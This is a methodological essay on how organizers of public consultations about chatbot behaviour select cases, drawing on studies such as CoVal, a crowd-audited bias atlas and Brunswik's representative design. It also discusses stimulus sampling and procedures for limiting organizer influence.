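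Organizers sometimes choose cases because earlier respondents disagreed about them. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tested an interface that shows users the decisions behind many possible answers to a request. For one part of the study, they took 15 "high-disagreement" requests from CoVal and let five computer science students choose one each. In one request, a landlord wants to push out a single mother of three because he finds her annoying. In another, someone wants help with a speech arguing that honour killings, though regrettable, maintain tribal order. Five of the 15 refer to religion.

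The students first ranked CoVal's four answers and described what an ideal answer would do. Then they spent about 35 minutes exploring other possible answers in the new interface. One student had chosen a question about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries, and at first wanted the chatbot to say that the products promote a harmful standard of beauty. After using the interface, the student preferred an answer that gave the historical and commercial background and asked what the user wanted to explore.

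Two of the five students changed their ideal answer in this way, and the others added reasons, offers of help or further considerations. CoVal's four answers may therefore have given people too little to think about. But the sample was tiny, and the students might have changed their minds anyway if they had spent another half hour thinking about the request.

Divisive requests suited this study because an interface for exploring different answers isn't much use when everyone wants the same one. OpenAI had already selected disputable sections of its rules, and Ye and colleagues kept 15 requests on which people disagreed. A reader who treated these requests as typical would greatly overestimate how often people disagree about what a chatbot should do. The "high conflict" filter for sacrificial dilemmas, which excluded Transplant, carries the same risk.

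The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit research organization, used even fewer cases in 2024. It presented 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion, and had a language model interview them about the values that should guide the reply. An interview can reveal much more about a person's reasons than a ranking can. But with only three requests, the organizers couldn't tell whether people would apply the same values to most other questions users ask.

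### Cases that already show a bias

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked which of an AI system's apparent biases most needed investigation, rather than how the system should behave. Earlier audits had focused on areas such as hiring and criminal justice. To cover more of ordinary life, the team started with the American Time Use Survey, a government survey that sorts daily activities into 17 broad domains. They paired 268 activities with each of three demographic dimensions (race, gender identity and political ideology), for 804 combinations.

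For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable courses of action. Instances of the same model then played 20 characters from each demographic group and chose what to do. In one case, a character at an event could take a preprinted name tag or make one, and every non-binary character made one. The researchers kept a case only if the groups' choices differed significantly. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 could write up to three replacements, each time with information about how the last attempt had failed.

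Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If the groups didn't really differ, a single test at the usual 5% threshold would still show a difference 5% of the time, and at least one of four independent tests would do so about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Most of the differences probably weren't due to chance, though. When the team tested two other companies' models on the cases they showed to the public, the groups' choices followed the same order more than 90% of the time.

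The search produced 506 cases. The researchers used 306 of them in the public part of the study, six for each pairing of one of 17 domains with one of three demographic dimensions. This balance prevents a few familiar subjects from dominating the set, but it doesn't reflect how much time people spend on each activity.

Five hundred American adults then compared the cases in pairs and chose which one deserved priority for an AI-bias review. They couldn't answer that both cases were serious or that neither was. The instructions told them that every case showed a disparity. Because the cases were all of this kind, the study couldn't measure how often AI agents treat groups differently. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the atlas as a collection of discoveries.

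When different participants judged the same pair of cases, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Still, some cases emerged as clear priorities over 8,010 comparisons. The researchers had taken care to balance the domains of activity, but domain explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Participants responded more to details such as how much was at stake and whether every character in a group had made the same choice. GPT-5.4 had written the situations and made the characters' choices, and the researchers had filtered the cases to keep those with the clearest splits.

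Participants also overlooked some stereotypes because they found them believable. They gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority, including the one about name tags, which ranked 276th out of 306. One participant wrote that it "seems believable" for non-binary people to make their own name tags. Because participants were comparing cases, they could pass over this one in favour of one that looked more alarming.

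### The projects compared

The table lists what each organizer supplied or selected. The omissions are those that most limit what the verdicts can show.

| Project | Who supplied the cases | Source and filter | Answer format | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, case repositories | Researchers, with experts, GPT-4 and crowd workers | 33 seed cases, many from Reddit, varied along facts that experts named | Ratings of five kinds of reply | Subjects absent from the seed cases |
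| Collective Constitutional AI | Nobody, as participants voted on rules | Example statements from the organizers and moderated statements from participants | Votes on statements | Conflicts between rules in particular situations |
| PRISM | Participants | Any topic, something important to them, or something controversial | Ratings of live answers from language models | Several people's views on the same request, and answers with varied values |
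| Meaning Alignment Institute | Organizers | Three deliberately divisive requests | Interview with a language model | Nearly all other subjects |
| Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment | Researchers and annotators | Prepared requests and the annotators' own | Choice among four answers, three written to differ | Differences between answers that the organizers didn't seek |
| OpenAI, collective alignment and CoVal | OpenAI, using language models | Synthetic requests seeded from 12 disputable sections of the Model Spec | Ranking of four answers, with ratings of criteria | Subjects missing from the Spec, and rules OpenAI considered settled |
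| Ye and colleagues, reuse of CoVal | OpenAI, with a selection by the researchers | 15 requests on which people had disagreed | Ranking of four answers, then exploration of many more | Requests on which people agree |
| Alexander and colleagues, bias atlas | GPT-5.4, with screening by researchers | Everyday activities in equal shares, kept only if groups' choices differed | Choice of which of two cases to review first | Cases without a disparity, and the answers "both" and "neither" |

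## Is there a neutral population of cases to sample from?

Pollsters draw people from a country's population at random so that their own opinions don't affect who answers. An organizer could try to sample cases the same way, instead of writing them, as OpenAI did, or having participants supply them, as PRISM did. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed sampling situations this way and called the method representative design.

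Brunswik thought his colleagues had a double standard. They worried about which people they studied, but then tested those people on a few situations invented for the laboratory and assumed that the results would hold elsewhere. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he avoided this in a study of how well people judge size. Over four weeks, an experimenter stopped a student at random moments in her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. The 180 situations all came from the student's ordinary life, so Brunswik had some basis for claiming that the results applied to it.

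Brunswik preferred to sample situations at random, though he also considered filling quotas for different kinds of situation or covering the whole population. His student Kenneth Hammond later allowed researchers to write the cases themselves if the features occurred as often, and in the same combinations, as they do in reality. Even Brunswik's followers rarely met this condition. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in which these followers had written the cases, and 33 of them used a factorial design, which combines every level of one feature with every level of the others. The researchers did not remove the unrealistic combinations in any of those 33 studies.

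### Do representative cases give different results?

Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's judgements of realistic and artificial cases. Six reported differences and three did not. In one study, 18 judges in San Diego set bail for invented defendants, and three of the four features the researchers varied affected the amount. When the researchers observed five of the judges in 105 real bail hearings, only one feature had a significant effect. In another study, livestock experts seemed to use at least nine features to rate pigs described on paper, but fewer than three to rate pigs in photographs. This second result is weaker evidence, because the experts saw only eight photographs, too few for a statistical analysis to detect many influences.

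Even when the choice of cases changes how people weight features, the change may not matter much in practice. Business students weighted two features of a car differently depending on whether the cars they rated had realistic combinations of features. But the weights from either set of cars predicted their ratings of other cars equally well.

Research on overconfidence provides stronger evidence. In a typical experiment, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. When researchers picked the questions, people were 66.7% confident on average, but only 52.9% of their answers were right. When researchers drew pairs of German cities at random, average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of the answers were right. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* (Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2006) cites a review of 130 data sets in which overconfidence averaged 9 percentage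 points with selected questions and 1 point with randomly drawn ones. Researchers had tended to pick questions on which a usually reliable clue misleads people. For example, a busy airport usually suggests a large city, but Baltimore had more inhabitants than Atlanta, which has one of the world's busiest airports.

So psychologists had partly mistaken an effect of choosing tricky questions for a defect in human judgement. An organizer who studies only divisive dilemmas could make a similar mistake about public opinion, and it would be harder to detect. Researchers could compare people's confidence with their accuracy because questions about cities have correct answers. Moral cases have no agreed correct answers, so an organizer can't discover that a set of cases is unrepresentative by noticing that respondents get too many wrong.

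### What should a chatbot's cases represent?

Brunswik sampled from everyday surroundings because he thought people's perception had adapted to them, and he wanted to study how well it worked there. People didn't develop their moral judgement by ranking chatbot replies, and chatbot companies keep changing what people can do with their products, so an organizer needs another reason to prefer one population of requests to another.

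The obvious candidate is real usage, with each kind of request appearing as often as users send it. The organizer doesn't have to guess which cases matter, and mistakes on common requests affect the most people. But sampling by frequency lets only current users influence the mix of cases, even though chatbots also affect many people who don't use them. For example, the sample would include requests from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, but the women he turns away may never send a request that could be sampled.

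What people ask chatbots also changes over time. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that people first used chatbots mainly for help at work, but increasingly ask for emotional support and for advice on health, money and everyday decisions. A sample of early requests would underrepresent these subjects. Companies also influence the mix, because users stop asking for things that a chatbot always refuses.

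Sampling by frequency gives a request for a birthday poem the same weight as a question about an overdose, so an organizer may prefer to sample by stakes. In 1969 the psychologist Mats Björkman similarly suggested that experiments use samples "biased towards those aspects which are considered important" for people's adaptation to the real world. Dhami and colleagues think this dilutes representative design, but it suits an organizer whose main aim is to prevent serious harm.

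Somebody then has to judge how much worse some harms are than others. Suppose users send 10,000 routine requests for every ten dangerous ones. In a random sample of a thousand, about one will be dangerous. If a bad answer to a dangerous request does 500 times as much harm as a bad answer to a routine one, weighting by harm raises the dangerous requests to a third of the set (5,000 / 15,000). If it does 5,000 times as much harm, they make up 83%. Usage logs can supply the number of each kind of request, but not the ratio of harms. People also judge importance on different grounds. When Alexander and colleagues asked participants which biased decisions most needed review, one participant chose a case about a rash over one about name tags because a rash could be a sign of illness. Another chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

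Organizers who have little time with each respondent may choose requests on which people disagree. This is reasonable, because they would learn almost nothing from a thousand verdicts on whether a chatbot should help with a birthday poem. But leaving out requests on which people agree can make the public look more divided than it is, as the filter that excluded Transplant did. The method also treats a question as settled when a large majority agrees. Suppose a policy harms a group that makes up 5% of respondents, and everyone in that group objects while everyone else approves. The organizers will see 95% agreement and may drop the case as uncontroversial.

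Another option is to include some cases for every rule in a rulebook. This makes sense when the purpose is to test the rules, and it ensures that unfashionable ones aren't forgotten. But it also keeps the categories of whoever wrote the rulebook. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a dataset of dilemmas for testing language models that uses 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Using both companies' principles makes the list less dependent on either, but both companies sell AI models and may have overlooked the same things. If the list has no category for loyalty, for example, a dilemma could still involve loyalty to a friend, but comparing the results by value wouldn't show it.

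Finally, an organizer can ask participants to nominate cases. People often know about problems in their own lives that a company hasn't considered, and Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest letting participants supply the situations when researchers don't know which population to sample. Their model is Brunswik's study, but Brunswik chose the moments at random, so the student couldn't wait for something interesting. An open call attracts people with free time and strong opinions, who are likely to send in familiar problems. People also can't nominate a harm they haven't noticed. Someone who gets worse advice because a chatbot has guessed their race will probably never see the advice others got.

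### How many topics is politics?

Giving every topic equal weight does not avoid these choices, because the organizer must still decide what counts as one topic. Suppose the topics are health, money, relationships and politics, each supplying 25% of the cases. A colleague then decides that politics is too broad and splits it into elections, immigration and policing, so three of the six topics are now political. That split alone raises politics to 50% of the cases and lowers health to about 17%.

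Splitting politics into several categories also changes the overall results. If people agree with a chatbot's policy in 60% of political cases and 90% of the others, the split lowers total agreement from 82.5% to 75%. Both lists are reasonable, and a critic who saw only one would have little reason to suspect bias.

Alexander and colleagues gave each of the 17 domains in the American Time Use Survey an equal share of the cases. The weights therefore depended on categories that statisticians had designed to record how people spend their day. If the statisticians had merged two domains, the activities in them would have supplied about 6% of the cases instead of 12%.

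Weighting by usage solves this problem. If 5% of requests are political, they remain 5% of the total however finely the organizer divides them. But the organizer still has to choose between counting requests and counting users, and can't determine from the logs which is fairer. Suppose 90 people each ask a chatbot one question about a relationship, while ten programmers each send it 30 questions about code. Code accounts for 77% of the requests (300 / 390) but only 10% of the users. Counting requests gives heavy users more influence, while counting users gives someone who relies on the chatbot all day the same weight as someone who tried it once.

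### What random sampling leaves to the organizer

A random draw prevents an organizer from picking the cases most likely to produce a favoured answer. But Hoffrage and Hertwig show that the list the cases are drawn from can still change the result. Hoffrage asked Austrian students which of two American cities had more inhabitants. Ten students saw cities drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 people, and another ten saw cities drawn at random from those with more than 400,000. The first group's average confidence was 1.6 percentage points lower than the percentage they got right, and the second group's was 12.1 points higher.

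Ten students is a small sample, but another 40 judged pairs that Hoffrage had arranged in various ways, and again only those who saw the larger cities were clearly overconfident. A researcher who sampled at random from the first list could report that people know the limits of their knowledge, while one who sampled at random from the second could report that they don't.

Hoffrage and Hertwig doubt that the problem of choosing a population has a general solution. A fair sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest, and also of the ten largest. Similarly, an insurer's estimate of a customer's risk of dying within ten years depends on whether the insurer compares the customer with people of the same age, the same occupation or the same state of health. For a chatbot, a computer could draw a fair sample from all requests, from only those in English, or from only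 those that the company's safety filter let through.

Organizers usually edit a list before they sample from it. Alexander and colleagues removed 114 of the time-use survey's 465 specific activities, some because they were catch-all entries or concerned data quality and others because they seemed unsuitable. Some removals were necessary, since nobody can write a sensible scenario about a missing answer. But judging an activity "unsuitable" is a choice about content, and sampling randomly from the remaining activities can't reverse it.

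Sometimes researchers can sample only the cases that other people make available. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports a survey about system prompts, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users don't see. The researchers took their examples from the most prominent developers that publish these prompts, so respondents couldn't judge the instructions that companies keep secret. Those may be the ones the public would most object to.

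After an item is drawn, someone still has to turn it into a case. The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* began as 1,040 short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, expanded each question into ten detailed stories, and the researchers used 3,000 of them. The question about the child doesn't specify the illness, who would believe the lie, or whether anyone else could help. A random draw can select among the ten stories, but the model has already made up those facts in each one.

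Using real requests reduces an organizer's freedom to shape a case but doesn't remove it. An organizer who takes a message from a company's logs still has to decide whether to show the rest of the conversation, what to delete for privacy and which replies people will compare. If a landlord wants to push out a single mother and mentioned three messages earlier that she was behind on the rent, leaving out that earlier message would change the case.

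### How neutral does a set need to be?

Defenders of representative sampling can accept all this and reply that a sample only has to be neutral enough. Hoffrage and Hertwig take this view of psychology experiments. They point out that some populations are small and complete, such as all the states in Africa, and that researchers can often measure which things people encounter most. An organizer could likewise use every complaint a company received in March. The organizer would still have to defend choosing complaints, and choosing March, but couldn't quietly drop an awkward complaint. This is much better than choosing cases one by one, and it suits an organizer who wants to know how people would judge a chatbot's everyday work.

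Representative sampling is an inefficient way to find out which principle people hold. Hoffrage and Hertwig illustrate this with two rules people might use to guess which of two cities is larger. One is to choose the city whose name they recognize, and the other is to choose the city whose name comes to mind faster. The rules give different answers for only a tiny proportion of the 3,403 possible pairs of the 83 largest German cities, but for a much larger share of the 45 pairs formed by the ten largest. A researcher who wants to know which rule people use should therefore prefer the less representative set.

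Foot and Thomson chose unusual moral cases because the theories they were comparing all condemn most killings, so typical cases would not show where the theories differ. Caputo makes a related point about courts. A judge can follow earlier decisions when they clearly settle a new case, but has to consider justice, policy or principle when they support several answers. If chatbots are similar, the requests that reveal most about people's values will be unusual ones, and a random sample will contain few of them.

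Organizers who choose revealing cases have to avoid generalizing from them. In *Visions of rationality*, Chase and colleagues (1998) compare psychologists' use of trick questions with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion is very reliable, but vision scientists don't conclude from it that people are bad at judging length. Similarly, a request that splits respondents evenly may be an excellent test of two principles but poor evidence that the public is divided about chatbots. Revealing cases also can separate only the principles that somebody has thought to compare.

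Others argue that the people affected should decide which cases matter. This is mainly a claim about who has the right to choose the cases. A tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to plan an eviction has a stake in the chatbot's rules, and might reasonably object to having no say in which requests the public considers, even if a company's sample were flawless.

But the landlord is affected too, and somebody has to decide how many cases each side may propose. People who look at the same case can also disagree about whether it shows a problem. In Alexander and colleagues' study, participants interpreted 31 cases in opposite ways. In one, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it realistic. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including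 the communities that the cases portray and keeping a record of dissent. This is more promising than looking for a single representative of each group, because it gives affected people influence over the agenda without assuming that they agree.

No set of cases is neutral. Every population considered here gives extra weight to something, whether heavy users, serious harms or people who answer open calls. The remaining position is that the organizer's duty is therefore to disclose how the cases were chosen and test whether other choices would change the result. Disclosure is reasonable, but it isn't enough, because the organizer still has to choose which cases to use. For example, a company that asked only about birthday poems could disclose that and still learn nothing about dangerous requests.

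### Are all sets equally biased?

Even if no set of cases is neutral, some can be less biased than others, just as a bathroom scale that is off by a gram is better than one that is off by ten kilos. An organizer therefore still has a reason not to pick a set just because it is convenient.

Once an organizer has chosen a target population of cases, they can calculate the error from using a particular set of cases. In the earlier example of the legal chatbot, 10% of real users faced a criminal charge, and recommending a lawyer had an average effect of −0.15. A set with 12% criminal cases would give −0.14, while the set with 50% gave +0.05. Neither matches the target, but only the 50% set would mislead the organizer about whether people like the recommendation on average.

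The comparison depends on a target that somebody had to choose, but people who disagree about the target may still agree about the result. Suppose one person wants to sample by frequency, another by stakes and a third by nomination, and their targets contain between 5% and 25% criminal cases. The average effect then lies between −0.175 and −0.075, so all three can conclude that the recommendation is unpopular on average without settling whose target is right. If one of them wanted 60% criminal cases, the effect for that target would be +0.10, and they would have to argue about which target to use.

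Some sets of cases are also poor by almost any standard. A set of legal cases with several businesses that sell their customers' data and no tenant facing eviction would probably fall short whether the organizer cared about common problems, serious harm or what tenants themselves wanted to ask. The organizer can see that adding an eviction case would improve the set without having a theory of neutrality.

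Some sets of cases are better than others, but there need not be a best one. Suppose one set has a single request about suicide among a thousand ordinary ones, and in another, half the requests are about suicide. The first is better for learning whether people approve of how a chatbot treats most of its users, and the second is better for learning how they want it to treat someone in danger. An organizer with time for only one set has to decide which question matters more, and cannot work that out from the requests alone.

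## What can organizers do to limit and expose their influence?

A good procedure can keep one person's preferences from deciding the result and help outsiders see which choices affected it, though no procedure will give an organizer a neutral set of cases. Suppose a company wants to ask the public when its chatbot should refuse a lawful request. One user wants a plan for eating 800 calories a day, another wants to find a former partner's new address in public records, and a third wants a rude song about the local mayor. The company can afford 1,000 respondents, each of whom will judge 20 requests.

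### Fixing the question in advance

The company should start by publishing the decision it will make and the target population of cases. The decision might be how the chatbot should reply by default to an adult who gives no reason for asking. The target population might be every lawful request from the past three months that the chatbot refused or that a safety reviewer marked as risky. If the company publishes both before it sees any verdicts, it can't quietly drop a group of requests because the public's verdicts on them were awkward.

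Respondents should also know what is open to change. OpenAI acknowledges that it is less likely to adopt the public's proposals for rules higher in the Model Spec's instruction hierarchy. If a company names its fixed rules in advance, people can object to them or decide that the consultation isn't worth their time.

Publishing a plan takes little effort, but it can commit the company to a bad target. The target here leaves out requests that people no longer send because they expect a refusal. If the company notices the gap halfway through, it can change the target and report the results for both versions. Announcing plans in advance plausibly helps, but the benefit is unproven. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) registered their own analyses beforehand, but noted that researchers had yet to demonstrate that this reduces bias.

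### Collecting cases from people who disagree

The company's records contain only what its users have asked. It can fill some of the gaps with complaints, questions from online forums, and cases suggested by, for example, doctors who treat eating disorders or charities that help stalking victims. Feng and colleagues looked for legal cases in news coverage and court decisions as well as on Reddit. Several sources help only if they are independent, since three collections that all began on the same forum will have the same gaps.

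Each case should be labeled with its source so that the company can check whether verdicts differ by source. Combining sources takes time because editors have to remove duplicates and private details. Every edit also gives them some influence over the case. Even the combined sources will miss a harm that nobody has noticed.

The company could then ask people with opposed views to turn the raw requests into cases. Landy and colleagues observe that researchers who think moral judgement is intuitive tend to write simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it depends on reasoning tend to write complicated ones that set values against each other. Each group may then find support for its own theory. Similarly, a free-speech campaigner might write that the user looking for a former partner wants to return a box of photographs, while a campaigner against stalking might mention that the former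 partner has moved twice in a year.

If both campaigners write cases and each can veto the other's, neither can slant the whole set. But they might agree to drop a case that embarrasses them both. The company can reduce this danger by letting them veto only a detail or phrase, which forces a rewrite, instead of a whole subject. It can also require a written reason for each veto and show some of the vetoed cases to respondents anyway. Both campaigners may also care little about the dieter, and no one will object on behalf of people whose views neither campaigner shares. Landy and colleagues didn't use vetoes, so their experiment doesn't show whether vetoes would make the results depend less on the writers.

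Alexander and colleagues used a blind check that could help here. Two researchers read each scenario without knowing which demographic trait it was meant to test, then tried to guess the trait. If both guessed correctly, the wording had probably made it obvious, and they discussed whether to keep the scenario. They reviewed 40 scenarios for this problem and removed 26. The company could similarly ask outsiders to guess which campaigner wrote each case, and send cases back for rewriting if the outsiders could easily tell.

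Once the writers have finished, the company should draw at random from the acceptable cases so that it can't pick its favourites. It should draw a fixed number from each of several published categories, or strata. Our company might use three: requests that could harm the user, requests that could harm somebody else, and offensive requests with no obvious victim. Strata guarantee that rare kinds of request appear, but the draw may still leave out a particularly revealing case. Nor can a random draw correct badly chosen strata or a slanted list of cases.

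### Why the number of cases matters

If all 1,000 respondents judge only the song about the mayor, the company will know precisely what they think of that song but very little about what they think of offensive requests in general. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes the same mistake in psychology. When researchers use one example to represent a whole category, the sample size is effectively one, however many people take part.

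Their best illustration concerns child witnesses. Some studies had found that jurors believed children less than adults, others that they believed children more, and others no difference. Most had used just one child and one adult reading from the same script. Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people rate each witness. Credibility varied much more within each age group than between groups, so a randomly chosen child had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had depended mostly on which child and which adult the researchers happened to pick.

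Recruiting more people can make such an error worse. Suppose adults are more credible than children on average, but the two groups overlap by about half. Wells and Windschitl calculate that a researcher who picks one child and one adult at random has a 10.7% chance of picking a child who is more credible than the adult. If that happens, the difference will be statistically significant with enough participants, and the researcher will confidently report the opposite of the truth. A company that compared one health request with one political request could make the same mistake.

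For a consultation in which everyone judges every case, the variance of the average verdict is roughly

C/k + P/n + E/(nk)

Here k is the number of cases and n is the number of people. C measures how much the average verdict differs from case to case, and P measures how much people differ in their general willingness to refuse. E covers everything else, such as one person's particular dislike of one request. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the survey's result and the result from every case and person in the target populations.

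Suppose verdicts are "refuse" (1) or "don't refuse" (0), with C = P = 0.04 and E = 0.16. A C of 0.04 means the share of people who would refuse a request typically differs from the average by about 20 percentage points. With 20 cases and 1,000 people, the variance is 0.04/20 + 0.04/1,000 + 0.16/20,000 = 0.00205. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which adding people doesn't reduce.

| People | Cases in the set | Cases each person judges | Standard error |
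|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.016 |

With 20 cases, the company's estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and recruiting 9,000 more people barely changes it. With 200 cases, the margin is about three points. The last row shows that nobody has to judge all 200. If each person judges a different 20 and every case gets the same number of verdicts, the last term becomes E/(20n), which is still tiny. The company would collect 20,000 verdicts, the same number as in the first row, and its only added expense would be writing more cases.

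These have to be 200 separate requests, though. Suppose the company starts with 20 requests and has a language model write ten variations of each. If three-quarters of C comes from differences between the original requests, the standard error is about 0.040, not much better than with 20 cases.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* applies the same reasoning to an experiment's chance of detecting a real effect, which typically doesn't approach 100% however many participants the researchers add. The paper gives the example of research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all of that research used a single set of problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

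The formula accounts only for the error that comes from drawing cases at random. If the company's list contains too many requests from stalkers and too few from people looking for lost relatives, 200 cases will give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. The narrower margin of error may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to the aim of choosing stimuli that represent those not chosen. He and two colleagues propose choosing stimuli for internal validity instead. This is good advice for testing whether a stated reason changes people's verdicts, because the versions with and without the reason should be otherwise alike. But the company's default reply will apply to many requests that no respondent saw, so the company also needs cases that resemble those requests.

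Category names make the problem easy to miss. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists and students a made-up study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions, and the man got help more often. Some read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while others read about Frank and Judy. Of the psychology faculty who read the names, 63% pointed out that the study needed more men and women, compared with 8% of those who read the general labels. Only 48 faculty members replied, so the groups were small. Still, the company can easily apply the lesson by reporting that people would allow a rude song about a mayor, rather than that they would allow political satire.

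### Letting respondents challenge the cases

The company can give respondents several replies to choose from: help, help with a warning, ask a question first, or refuse. Respondents should also be able to reject all of these and write their own. This reduces the company's control over which answers are available. The choice of available answers greatly affected the results in Bigman and Gray's first study of driverless cars.

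People may also correct the organizer if given the chance. The sliders on the Moral Machine's slider page started at a rough estimate of each user's preferences, and more than 99% of users moved at least one, according to Awad and colleagues. Some may have moved them just for fun, but an organizer who published the estimates unchecked would have attributed to users preferences that they wanted to adjust.

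Respondents who have already finished the survey can't choose an answer that someone else writes in later. The company could therefore run a pilot with 100 people before the main survey and add any reply that several of them propose. Someone has to decide which proposals are similar enough to combine, so the company should publish the original proposals where privacy allows. It should also test more than one wording of each new reply, since rewording the equal-treatment option may have changed its popularity in the car studies.

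Respondents may also want facts the case doesn't give. Someone judging the address request might ask whether the former partner has a court order against the user. The company can truthfully answer that the chatbot doesn't know, then let the respondent choose a reply in which the chatbot asks the user. If many people in the pilot ask about court orders, the company can write versions of the case with and without one. This lets respondents help decide which facts the company varies, though they can't ask about a danger that hasn't occurred to them.

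The company can encourage people to think beyond one user by borrowing a question from Feng and colleagues, who asked workers how likely a reply was to harm others who ask the same thing. A respondent who would help this dieter may hesitate when thinking about everyone who wants to eat 800 calories a day.

### Varying the facts and showing what was left out

The company could write four versions of each case, with or without the user's age and with or without a reason for asking. If different respondents see different versions, the company can measure how much each detail affects their verdicts, instead of having every verdict depend on the same choice of details. The case for doing this is strong, because even changing "will" to "100% chance" affected approval in Shou and colleagues' dilemmas.

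Testing four versions of each case makes the results for individual cases less precise. With 200 cases, there are 800 texts, and 20,000 verdicts provide only 25 for each. A result based on 25 people can easily be wrong by 20 points, so the company can't settle any one request this way. But it will have 5,000 verdicts for each combination of details, enough to see whether giving a reason generally changes people's verdicts. Verdicts on the version with no reason answer the question the company announced at the start, and verdicts on the others help explain why people disagree.

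The order of cases affected verdicts in the trolley experiments, so the company should also randomize it. Randomizing lets the company measure the effect but doesn't remove it.

Finally, the company can publish every case it rejected and explain why. Critics could then look for a pattern, such as the removal of most requests about sex, and survey their own respondents on the rejected cases. Alexander and colleagues did part of this by reporting how many scenarios they removed for each reason and releasing the ones they kept. Some rejected requests may contain private details that the company has to remove or summarize, and outsiders will have to trust those summaries. Outsiders also can't inspect cases that nobody wrote. Publishing the rejected cases doesn't directly change the survey's results, so its value depends on whether critics read them and whether the company expects them to.

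### When independent teams write the materials

The strongest evidence that designers influence results comes from experiments in which several teams were given the same brief. Landy and colleagues asked 15 teams to design study materials for up to five research questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious prejudice. One question was whether people think better of someone who keeps working after they no longer need the money. The teams didn't know what answer anyone expected or what the other teams were doing. Including the original researchers' materials, there were 64 sets, and participants were randomly assigned to them.

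For four of the five questions, different sets of materials gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. Even on the question with the narrowest range, the effects ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. In the first sample of about 7,500 people, chance explained at most 24% of the variation between sets on any question. A second sample of about the same size gave similar overall results.

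Choosing better writers probably wouldn't have solved the problem. No team consistently got larger effects than the others, and the results were similar when Landy and colleagues dropped 18 sets that other scientists had rated as uninformative. The range may understate the usual differences between designers, because Landy and colleagues recruited the teams through their own professional networks and limited them to short online surveys.

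Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, used many more designs to test one question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They asked teams to design online experiments and let each team decide what counted as competition and as moral behaviour. They drew 50 of the 95 designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. About 400 people took part in each experiment, 18,123 in total.

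On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied across designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169. If the true effects are normally distributed, about 30% of such designs would show competition improving behaviour, even with unlimited participants. The designs' quality ratings explained almost none of the variation, though the evidence of variation was weaker among the better-rated half.

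Both projects give our company a good reason not to rely on one team, although they tested scientific hypotheses and so don't show how much two sets of chatbot requests would differ. The company could give two teams the same brief, have each follow the whole procedure separately, and assign 500 respondents at random to each team's 100 cases. Without random assignment, a difference between the results might come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

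Two teams are still a small sample, and their agreement will be weak evidence if both consist of software engineers from the same city. As another easy check, the company can ask outsiders to read both sets and predict which will produce more refusals. Landy and colleagues had 141 scientists make predictions of this kind from the study materials, and the predictions correlated significantly with the results, even among studies of the same question. If most outsiders predict correctly, something visible in the texts is probably slanting the answers.

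If the company repeats the consultation the next year, it should draw new cases. In Landy and colleagues' second sample, the same materials tended to produce the same results, including results that other teams' materials contradicted. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new but comparable set of stimuli for this reason. The company may also want to keep a few old cases so that it can tell a change in public opinion from a change in the questions.

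### Which conclusions survive?

Once the company has both teams' verdicts, it can recalculate the total under several case mixes. Suppose 60% of the requests in the usage mix could harm the user, 10% could harm somebody else and 30% are merely offensive. A mix weighted by stakes changes these shares to 30%, 60% and 10%, and a third mix makes them equal. The table shows invented percentages of verdicts in favour of refusing.

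| | First team's cases | Second team's cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could harm the user | 20% | 35% |
| Could harm somebody else | 70% | 65% |
| Offensive, no obvious victim | 30% | 55% |
| Total, usage mix | 28% | 44% |
| Total, stakes mix | 51% | 55% |
| Total, equal mix | 40% | 52% |

The company can't claim that the public generally favours or opposes refusal, because overall support for refusal ranges from 28% to 55%. If it had hired only the second team and used equal shares, it would have reported a narrow majority for refusing. If it had hired only the first team and used the usage mix, it would have reported that a large majority want the chatbot to help.

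Two conclusions hold for each team, whatever the shares of the three kinds of request. Most verdicts favour refusing when the request could harm somebody else, and most oppose refusing when only the user is at risk. Before it sees the results, the company should decide what test a conclusion must pass. Otherwise it may be tempted to relax the test for a conclusion it likes.

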